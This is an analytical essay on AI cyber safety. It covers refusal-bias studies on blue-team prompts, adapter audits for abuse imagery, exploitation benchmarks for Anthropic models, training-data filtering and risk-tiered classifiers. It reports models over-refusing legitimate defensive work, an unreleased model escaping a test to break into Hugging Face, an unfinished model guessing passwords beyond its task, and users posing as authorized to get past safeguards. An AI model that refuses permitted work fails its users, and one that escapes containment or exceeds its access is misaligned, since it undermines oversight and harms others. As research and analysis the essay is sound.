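These miss rates assume that the adapters are independent. If several came from the same maker, the test would provide weaker evidence than the rates imply. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim near-perfect detection in practice, but the press release that announced the method in July 2026, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the result as "100 percent accuracy". That figure is recall, which doesn't count false positives.

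False positives would matter a great deal on a large site. Suppose a site screens 100,000 adapters in a month, 100 of which are for CSAM. If the audit finds all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 9% of its flags will be correct. At the false positive rate for FLUX.1-dev, only about 2% will be correct. That rate might fall with more noise samples, since security and computing constraints limited the researchers to 4 per adapter for FLUX.1-dev, compared with 512 for the other two generators.

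Checking the flags is also unusually hard, because a moderator can look at a flagged photograph but would have to generate an image to see what a flagged adapter produces. The audit flagged about 2–4% of the adult adapters as CSAM, and the researchers couldn't tell how many were mistakes and how many were abuse adapters nobody had noticed. A site could hold back flagged adapters while it examines their descriptions and any user reports. In Britain, it might eventually be able to send the most doubtful ones to an authorized tester.

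### How far indirect tests can replace direct ones

For a site that hosts adapters, an indirect audit is the better first step even where direct testing is legal. It can check every upload, and it creates no new images of victims. A direct test would make sense only for the few cases that other evidence can't settle.

The developer of a general-purpose generator can't rely on the same audit, because the audit estimates whether someone trained an adapter on abuse material, and an ordinary generator may be able to produce CSAM even if nobody trained it to. The researchers also exclude harmful abilities that appear only when someone combines adapters or merges models, and they leave testing complete pretrained models to future work. The paper supports the claim that the method can recognize adapters made to generate CSAM. This is narrower than Suriyakumar's statement in the press release that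 the method lets platforms test "whether a model is capable of generating CSAM".

The audit also doesn't test the filters around a commercial service. Developers can test some of these safely, for example by checking whether a text filter refuses a prohibited request before it reaches the generator. But they can't learn from such tests how often the whole system would fail against a determined offender.

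A direct test shows that the safeguards have failed if a tester obtains an illegal image. But even if no tester succeeds, a more skilled one still might, as happened with Anthropic's chatbot classifiers. A good result is also less useful for a downloadable model, because users can retrain it or remove its filters after release. AISI accepts that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse. Direct tests are therefore most useful for services that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once.

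No published comparison shows how well indirect tests predict the results of direct ones for general-purpose generators. The British defense could make such a comparison legal. Authorized testers could run both kinds of test on the same models and publish only the error rates. Developers in countries that still prohibit direct testing would then know how much to trust indirect tests.

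## What cyber defenders ask for and what models refuse

Someone who tests an image generator for CSAM needs legal permission. A blue team, which defends an organization's computers, usually has permission to work with attack material and does so every day. But that permission isn't visible to an AI model, which may refuse to help.

### The work of a blue team

A company's blue team needs hardly any knowledge of attackers to configure a firewall, which blocks network traffic the company has no use for. The team needs written rules and a good knowledge of the company's own systems. Hardening, which means turning off unneeded services and tightening settings, is similar. Defenders often work from published checklists, which they can mostly just follow because the people who wrote them understood attacks.

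Log analysis means going through the records that computers keep of logins, web requests and other events. Much of it depends on knowing what is normal, though descriptions of attackers' behavior help an analyst decide which unusual events to pursue. If one turns out to be an intrusion, the team moves on to incident response, which means working out what the intruder reached, shutting the intruder out and repairing the damage. Incident response requires adversary modeling, because the team has to guess the intruder's next steps to know where to look.

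Malware analysis and vulnerability assessment are closer to attacking. A malware analyst takes apart a malicious program to learn what it does, which requires understanding working attack code but not necessarily writing it. In a vulnerability assessment, a team looks for flaws in its own systems. A scanner that checks software versions against a list of known flaws needs only the list, but the team may have to exploit a flaw to prove it is serious, and that requires knowing how to carry out an attack.

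### A shared catalog of techniques

MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains a free public catalog of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues at each stage, such as getting in, avoiding detection or collecting data. Many organizations share these descriptions of attacker behavior, so if an analyst labels an alert with a technique from the catalog, another team can look up what it involves and what attackers tend to do alongside it.

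Attackers can also use catalogs of attack techniques. *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker who used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. One of the agents' jobs was to match new techniques to known cybersecurity frameworks. Having a catalog probably saved the attacker some organizing, but they still needed working code.

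Knowing the catalog doesn't make a model good at spotting attackers, either. Simbian, a startup that sells automated security monitoring, tested 11 models on records of activity from 105 attack procedures. Its researchers concluded that all 11 failed, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Security Today (2026) reported that one model scored 63% on its best tactic and 25% on Collection, and that mid-priced models such as GPT-5 detected only about 2%, often because they stopped looking too early. Unlike an attacker, who knows when a break-in has worked, a defender can't tell how many malicious events remain in the logs. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that a model needs a product built around it, and newer models may do better.

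GAO found that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. Defenders nevertheless use it to search source code for vulnerabilities, analyze large amounts of network data, and adapt system scans to newly discovered flaws. GAO notes that defenders have used other kinds of AI for decades. Unlike a traditional classifier, which only returns a score, a language model can refuse a request.

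### The competition study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, measured how often that happens. They analyzed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student blue teams defend live systems against professional red teams. Among three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, 6.6%.

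| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorization | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorization | 11.6% |

"Attack vocabulary" means any of 11 terms, such as "exploit" or "payload" (the part of an attack that does the damage). A prompt counted as having an authorization claim if it mentioned, for instance, the blue team or the competition.

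Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to how much a prompt resembled an attack and gave too little weight to its purpose. That could explain the figures for malware analysis and log analysis, but it doesn't fit hardening well, because hardening needs less knowledge of attackers than most of the other tasks yet had the highest refusal rate, 43.8%. That rate may be unreliable, since the paper doesn't give the number of prompts for each task and it could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16.

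Attack vocabulary was also rare. Judging from the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the 11 terms, and the models refused about 36 of those. Roughly 255 of the 291 refusals were therefore responses to prompts that contained none of the terms. The models refused half of the prompts that contained both an attack term and a claim of authorization, the highest rate for any combination in the study, but that rate appears to be based on about ten prompts.

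### Predicting a refusal

To find out what triggers refusals, the researchers trained classifiers to predict them. One used each prompt's embedding as input. Another's only input was whether the prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization.

They compared the classifiers by AUC, another name for the AUROC used in the audit of image-generator adapters. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half.

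Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect classification gives 1. A classifier using the embeddings scored 0.827, compared with 0.572 for one using attack vocabulary and authorization claims together. A classifier given only the task scored 0.569, and one given only the identity of the answering model scored 0.623.

Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

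Campbell and colleagues take this as evidence that refusals depend on a prompt's meaning and not on simple keyword matching. The embedding result supports the idea that similar requests get similar treatment. The low score for keywords is harder to interpret, because a rare word can't predict many refusals even if it has a strong effect. About 12% of refused prompts contained an attack term, compared with 4% of answered ones. If we pair each refused prompt with an answered one, most pairs contain no attack term, so a classifier that uses only those terms has to guess. Its AUC would be about 0.5 + (0.12 − 0.04)/2 = 0.54, even though prompts with an attack term were nearly three times as likely to be refused.

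The embeddings may also have an advantage because the paper doesn't mention removing duplicate prompts. If students sent many near-identical prompts, a classifier could do well on the test by recognizing ones that nearly matched its training data.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The study counted refusals with software that looked for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or a warning about misuse. Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. They judged 35% to be refusals, while the software counted 50%, so they describe their published rates as upper bounds.

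The software found refusals in only 12.2% of the full dataset, so the checked sample must have contained a much higher share of them. The reported agreement implies that the software wrongly counted 35 responses as refusals and missed 5. If the sample consisted of 100 responses that the software had flagged and 100 that it hadn't, the same error rates in the full dataset would mean that about 102 of the 291 counted refusals were wrong and about 105 others were missed, so the overall rate would hardly change.

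The comparisons between groups could still be inaccurate, because a helpful answer that ends with a warning about misuse counts as a refusal. Models probably add such warnings more often when asked about exploits than when asked about firewalls. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's figure also includes deflections and vague answers.

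The pattern may also exist partly because the requests with attack vocabulary are harder or riskier. The paper describes the prompts without that vocabulary as "semantically equivalent", but they are just the rest of the prompts in the dataset. A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for something more dangerous. For example, the paper prints a request for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. The student wanted it for training, but a model could reasonably hesitate.

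The researchers tried to isolate the effect of claiming authorization by rewriting refused prompts without the claim. The refusal rate among prompts that had originally made the claim fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or by about ten prompts. However, a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second try, and only the refused prompts got one. Some of them might have been answered with the original wording, and resending them unchanged would have shown how many.

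The study also can't show whether refusals prevent more harm than they cause, because it contains no requests from attackers. A model that never refused anything would have had a perfect score. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result, so it isn't clear that refusals made anyone defend worse. Students under time pressure may also phrase requests differently from professionals.

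Despite these problems, it is fairly good evidence that models from 2024 often refused requests from people with a legitimate reason to ask. The evidence about why they refused is much weaker.

### Why a model might distrust a claim of authorization

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) points out that an AI agent has no reliable way to check a user's claim to be on the blue team, and that asking for documents doesn't help much because people can forge them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request with one introduction and carried out the same request with another. A malicious user can choose whichever introduction works, so a model that believes what people say about themselves offers little protection.

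This is a reason to ignore the claim. Whether a model should also count it against the user depends on whether attackers make it more often than defenders. Suppose 5% of the people asking about a certain flaw are attackers, and half of them claim to be authorized. Suppose only 5% of defenders make the same claim, roughly the share in the competition prompts, since people working on their own systems seldom think to explain themselves. Attackers would then be about 34% of those claiming authorization. A model would be right to become more careful, although about two thirds of the people it inconvenienced would be honest. If both groups made the claim equally often, it would not help the model tell them apart.

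Campbell and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for their result, since attackers often pose as security researchers to get past a model's safeguards. They didn't measure how often real attackers do this, so their data can't show whether the models were too cautious. They want models to receive authorization through a trustworthy signal instead of a sentence in the prompt. This would require someone to check the user's identity outside the conversation.

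Refusals could cause more trouble for an AI agent than for a person, who can rephrase a question or do the job by hand. The National Academies describe a future in which AI continuously links tasks such as finding flaws, detecting threats and responding to incidents. If refusals of each task were independent and occurred at the rates in the competition study, an agent that had to analyze malware and then harden a system would meet at least one refusal about 63% of the time. Those rates come from old models, and Campbell and colleagues didn't test any agents.

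### What newer models do

Current models seem to refuse plainly harmless requests very rarely, but they still refuse some defensive work that involves real attack material. Nobody appears to have repeated the competition study on 2026 models, so we don't know whether attack words and claims of authorization still raise the refusal rate.

The clearest recent case involves log analysis, the task that had no refusals in 2024. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) later explained that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was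 full of attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

A student asking how to search a log and an investigator submitting the log of a real attack are both doing log analysis, but only the investigator has to include details of the attack in the prompt. Blocking the investigator's request was probably a mistake, even judged by how much an answer could help an attacker. An intruder might want to know what traces an attack has left, but a new exploit would help them much more.

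Hugging Face doesn't name the models that failed or report how many requests they blocked. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, but adds that this advice isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. GAO lists a related option for policymakers: requiring rule-based tools or manual procedures that can take over a critical function when an AI system fails.

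Models do better in developers' own tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* compares five models from 2026 on an internal set of cybersecurity requests. Four of them refused none of the harmless requests, and the other refused 1.1%. The models answered between 6.9% and 35.7% of the harmful or dual-use requests, with Grok 4.6 at the low end. But SpaceXAI counts every answer to a dual-use request as a failure, so the test doesn't penalize a model for refusing a defender's dual-use request. Much of the work in malware analysis and vulnerability assessment could fall into that category, so we can learn little about how models handle those tasks from a refusal rate of zero on harmless requests.

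On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have answered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* recounts an outside tester's report that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every cybersecurity question. Anthropic then loosened the safeguards on later versions. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. This would help defenders if most of the requests it now lets through are legitimate, but we can't tell that from the percentage alone.

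Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that newer models still judge a request by its appearance. They asked eight models to test websites for flaws, which is more red team than blue team work. Some of the targets were harmless practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one of these tasks, and two of them cited the real address as a reason. When the researchers placed their flawed pages within real websites, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused, though it had refused every task on the harmless servers. The instructions differed between the two tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

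## Leaving attack skills out of training

AI models sometimes make mistakes about which requests to refuse. A developer could avoid part of this problem by building a model that lacks the skill attackers want. In software security, such a model would be good at finding flaws for programmers to fix but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic has been trying versions of this since April 2026, and its test results give some indication of how far the two abilities can be separated.

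### From reducing a skill to not teaching it

The first attempt was with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had just announced Project Glasswing, under which it restricted access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and planned to test new safeguards on weaker models first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes Opus 4.7 as the first test case for that plan. Anthropic said in an announcement quoted by ITPro that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". That is, it tried to reduce the model's cyber skills without reducing its other skills.

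Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that its cyber ability stayed about the same. This could mean that the effort to reduce its cyber ability worked, but better coding might not have made this model a better hacker anyway. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction.

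Anthropic chose a milder approach for its next two Opus models. Quartz reports that the company withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8, released in May, and Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes whatever cyber skill the model has to general improvements.

A model given no practice at attacks can still know about them. The card mentions in general terms that the training data was filtered, but does not mention removing writing about security. The data therefore probably still included published accounts of exploits, along with a great deal of ordinary programming, which exploit writers also need to know.

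### What the tests measure

The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model when Opus 5 came out. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the results measure the models' capabilities and may not match what an ordinary customer would get.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
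| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits, out of about 830 targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: trials with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits, out of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from a Google project of the same name, is the only one of the three that tests both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Each target is a place where an open-source program accepts outside data. The model gets no hint about what might be wrong. It earns a low score for causing a crash through a memory error, higher scores for gaining more control over the program's memory, and the top score for controlling which instructions the program runs next. Anthropic counts any score above zero as finding a vulnerability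 and the top score as a complete exploit.

On this test, Opus 5 found flaws in only about five fewer targets than Mythos 5, but it produced 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. These counts are small. If the models were equally good at exploitation, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20.

The finding rate is also limited because it counts only flaws that cause a crash, so it would never include a missing check on who may see a record. The test may also have reached its ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a stronger model released in September, gives a finding rate of 78.7%, about the same as for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. If the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for every current model, OSS-Fuzz can't show which of these models is best at finding flaws.

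The Firefox test measures how well a model exploits flaws that have already been found. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 discovered in Firefox 147, and gets five attempts per group to build an exploit that copies a secret. The test runs only the part of Firefox that executes web pages' code, without the browser's outer defenses. A model gets partial credit for an intermediate step in exploiting a crash, and the scores show that Opus 5 got partway to an exploit almost as often as Mythos 5 but finished much less often. They don't measure how well either model finds vulnerabilities, although Anthropic concludes from the partial scores that Opus 5 is nearly as good at this as Mythos 5.

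ExploitBench also supplies the flaws, along with the patches that fixed them. All 41 flaws are in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The benchmark keeps standard defenses on and awards a flag for each of 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The averages in the table come from runs in which the testing software told a model to keep trying if it stopped early. The totals for full exploits also include runs without that prompting. Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by only 6% in flags but by 25% in full exploits.

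### Small differences and long chains

The results suggest that Opus 5 has most of Mythos 5's knowledge of exploitation but less often completes all the steps. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 60% of the trials where it had at least partial success, compared with 98% for Mythos 5.

A gap of this size could come from a fairly small difference in reliability. Suppose finishing an exploit takes ten more steps and one failure ruins the attempt. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 60% of its attempts (0.95¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time would finish 98%. Real exploits allow for retries, so the true numbers are surely different. Still, a model that often fails to finish may need only slightly more reliability, which tends to improve with each new generation of models.

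Exploitation skills can improve quickly even when a developer withholds cyber-focused training. Anthropic withheld it from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were released eight weeks apart. Between the two models, full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 of the 250 trials on the Firefox test. Withholding the training may have limited the increase, but it didn't prevent it.

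### Attacking a network

Attackers also use methods other than writing exploits. The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks, where an attacker has to move from computer to computer to reach a goal such as stealing data. These networks contain common weaknesses, including outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. AISI found that this version performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reproduces the results in its card.

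Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Only Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, and Opus 5 failed to do so. AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking a small company network with weak security once it had a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show how it would do against people actively defending one.

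CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack, gave a different result. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of its nine challenges, compared with 47.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for Opus 4.8. The results may differ because both sets of tests have few scenarios.

An attacker inside a badly run network may need little more than persistence and ordinary knowledge of computers. While Anthropic was using an unfinished version of Opus 5 for an ordinary task, the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Thinking of that requires no special training in attacks. A developer who withholds training in exploits can therefore end up with a model that is worse at one difficult kind of attack but about as good at several easier ones.

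### Why this is not an experiment

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploitation as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training. Anthropic did choose to avoid that training, but the comparison with Mythos 5 can't show how much of the gap the choice caused, because Opus 5 is a different model. It is sold as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and a cheaper model might well be less reliable over a long series of steps even with identical cyber training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes only part of the difference to the missing training.

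Cyber skill also rises with general ability among models that Anthropic did not optimize for cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, the weaker Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 2, and Opus 5 produced 99. These models differ in many other ways, but we would expect this order if much of the skill comes from being good at programming and long tasks.

A proper test would be to train one of two copies of a model on cyber tasks, then measure how well each copy finds vulnerabilities and how well it exploits them. The developer could then see whether the extra training improves exploiting much more than finding. If it improves both equally, leaving it out would hinder defenders as much as attackers.

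Anthropic also uses classifiers to block requests such as writing exploits, rather than relying on the gap alone to make Opus 5 safe. That is sensible, because a model that completes half of its Firefox exploits could still help an attacker a great deal.

A large and permanent gap would also hinder defenders, because exploiting flaws helps them decide which to fix first. A model that couldn't exploit flaws would be less suitable for a security team with a long backlog than for a programmer who plans to fix every flaw in a small project.

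### Opus 5.5 and the closing gap

Mythos 5.1 widened the gap between Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models, producing 17 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz and full exploits in 98.0% of Firefox trials. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, closing the gap by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model met or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in the card.

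*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the release, reports CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 33.7% in July, so the July scores are not comparable with these.

In the card's summary, Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks. If it didn't, general improvement alone took an Opus model past the best Mythos model of the time in about two months, and withholding training only delays the skill. If it did, the company gave up the restraint it had shown with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and the result is little evidence of whether such restraint works. Either way, Opus 5.5 lacks the combination that Opus 5 seemed to offer of strength at finding vulnerabilities and weakness at exploiting them.

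### Removing the knowledge itself

A stricter approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The best controlled evidence on this concerns biology, where the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove.

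Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This is small by current standards, which made it affordable to train several from scratch and compare them. The researchers could change the data and keep the rest of the training process the same, so the study has the matched comparison that Anthropic's results lack.

The filtered models learned much less of the targeted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because testing whether someone could really make a weapon would be unacceptable. They observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

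The researchers then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a few dozen steps are usually enough to defeat earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the safeguards used for comparison could withstand. This is probably because a safeguard added afterward mostly hides knowledge the model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. Collecting that much text would be another obstacle for an attacker.

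However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They lacked the facts but could read a document and answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one of several layers of defense.

### Giving the knowledge only to defenders

This weakness could be useful to defenders. A developer could train one model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate library, which the software would consult only for approved users. If an approved user proved dishonest, the developer could cut off that user's access to the library without retraining the model. This would work only where the developer runs the model or at least controls the library.

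Attackers can paste documents into the prompt as easily as defenders can, so filtering the training data offers less protection when attackers can find the removed information elsewhere. Filtering would help most with information that is hard to find or hard to recognize as important, and much less with the many attack techniques that security researchers have already published.

The biology results may also not carry over to software. The study mainly tested whether models knew certain facts, and a model can't easily work out from general principles how a particular virus behaves. Exploiting software depends more on skill. A model with a copy of the program can try something, see what happens and try again, so it may rediscover a technique nobody taught it. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that general training already provides much of what is needed. A larger model would presumably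 also be better at filling gaps in its training than the small models in the biology study.

Filtering might also weaken a model's ability to find flaws. O'Brien and colleagues looked for damage to abilities unrelated to dangerous biology, but finding flaws is closely related to exploiting them. A report on a serious vulnerability often explains the mistake, how an attacker could use it and how to repair it in the same few pages. Removing the whole report also removes an example of the mistake, while removing only the part about the attack may leave enough for a capable programmer to reconstruct the attack.

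Researchers could use the same method to answer the question for software by training matched models with and without documents on exploitation. They could then measure how well each model finds flaws, how well it exploits them, and how much better it exploits them when given the missing documents in its prompt. The filtered model would be useful to defenders if it still found flaws, exploited few of them on its own, and exploited many more with the documents. If it still exploited many flaws without the documents, withholding them would do little to stop an attacker.

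## Sorting cyber requests by risk

A developer can keep attack skills in a model and screen what people ask it to do, instead of leaving those skills out. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so it has the same ability to find and exploit software flaws. But it has stronger safeguards, including classifiers that look for signs of cyberattack work. Defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, so Anthropic had to decide which requests to block and how many mistakes to accept.

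### Passing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic explained at the launch that when the classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5 and the user sees a notice. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model.

Opus 5 uses a version of the same cyber classifiers. According to its system card, they work in the same two stages as Anthropic's chatbot classifiers. A probe screens all traffic, and a larger classifier checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained the system on examples of harmful cyber conversations and on attacks that automated red teams generated. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports the same training material for Fable 5. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents, because these could enable widespread abuse.

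The classifiers seem to recognize openly offensive work reliably. When Anthropic set them to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyberattack tests. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers handle disguised requests.

Passing a request to Opus 4.8 limits what an attacker can gain, since anyone could already use that model. A harmless user still gets an answer, but it may be much worse because Opus 4.8 is far weaker than Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

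### The four categories

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains the classifiers to tell apart. Penetration testing, in the second row, means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Stated reason | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the possible harm is very great | Block |
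| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack, and only the context shows whether it is legitimate | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Most use is defensive | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
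| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | The work improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Anthropic tries to allow much of the search for vulnerabilities, because security experts have long held that defenders gain more from published reports of flaws than attackers do, but it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. Fable 5 might therefore help a defender find a common flaw and then refuse to help build the working demonstration that GitHub requires before it pays for a report. Anthropic lists "bug bounties" such as GitHub's among the high-risk activities.

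### The safety margin

A diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) orders requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. A search for vulnerabilities is ambiguous, while a request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. A perfect classifier could start blocking where the ambiguous requests begin. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic starts blocking earlier, among requests that are probably harmless. A harmful request then gets through only if the classifier rates it as very safe.

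Anthropic calls this extra strip of blocked requests the safety margin. The diagram shows a narrow margin for earlier models and a much wider one for Fable 5. The wider margin covers much of the low-risk category, so Anthropic blocks many requests that it doesn't consider very worrying.

Suppose 10,000 security-related requests include 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifiers might block 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. With a wide margin, they might block 98 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The wider margin would block eight more harmful requests but also 1,800 more harmless ones, or 225 for each additional harmful request blocked.

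That could be a good trade if a single missed request might lead to a serious attack. It also depends on how much a wrongly blocked user loses, which is less if Opus 4.8 answers than if the request is refused. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate people but accepted them to make the model's other abilities widely available. The figures above are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give real ones, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right width.

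### How uplift changes with time

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. The example comes from a draft scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards.

Suppose a user gets a model to find Log4Shell when it should have refused. In December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw, the user would have gained a great deal. If the model did the same thing today, the user would gain nothing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the incident would get the lowest rating.

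Anthropic had recently faced a real case of this kind, in which uplift was evidently not the only factor in where it drew the boundary. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic suspended both models. It then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By the Log4Shell reasoning, the uplift was close to zero. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behavior before restoring Fable 5 on July 1, knowing it would flag more harmless coding and debugging.

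A classifier would also have trouble applying the uplift standard. The same request to check a program can turn up a common mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice, and nobody knows which until the model has checked it. A classifier can also examine the answer, but establishing that other models would have missed the flaw requires testing them on the same program. Anthropic doesn't explain how its classifiers make this judgment.

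New releases also change the baseline. Opus 5, released on July 24, found flaws in nearly as many targets as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, and anyone may use it to search source code. After that, other widely available models could probably find all but a few of the flaws that Fable 5 could find in source code.

### Activities that are hard to place

Anthropic prohibits help with evading security software, though it acknowledges that defenders do this regularly. A company that wants to know whether its antivirus software would notice a skilled intruder has to test it with something designed to avoid detection. Anthropic prohibits help with evasion because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks. The same is true of exploits, but Anthropic puts those in the high-risk category. The category matters because Anthropic describes the block on high-risk work as temporary, lasting until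 it can limit access to trustworthy users. It doesn't say the same of prohibited work, although it may move individual items to another category.

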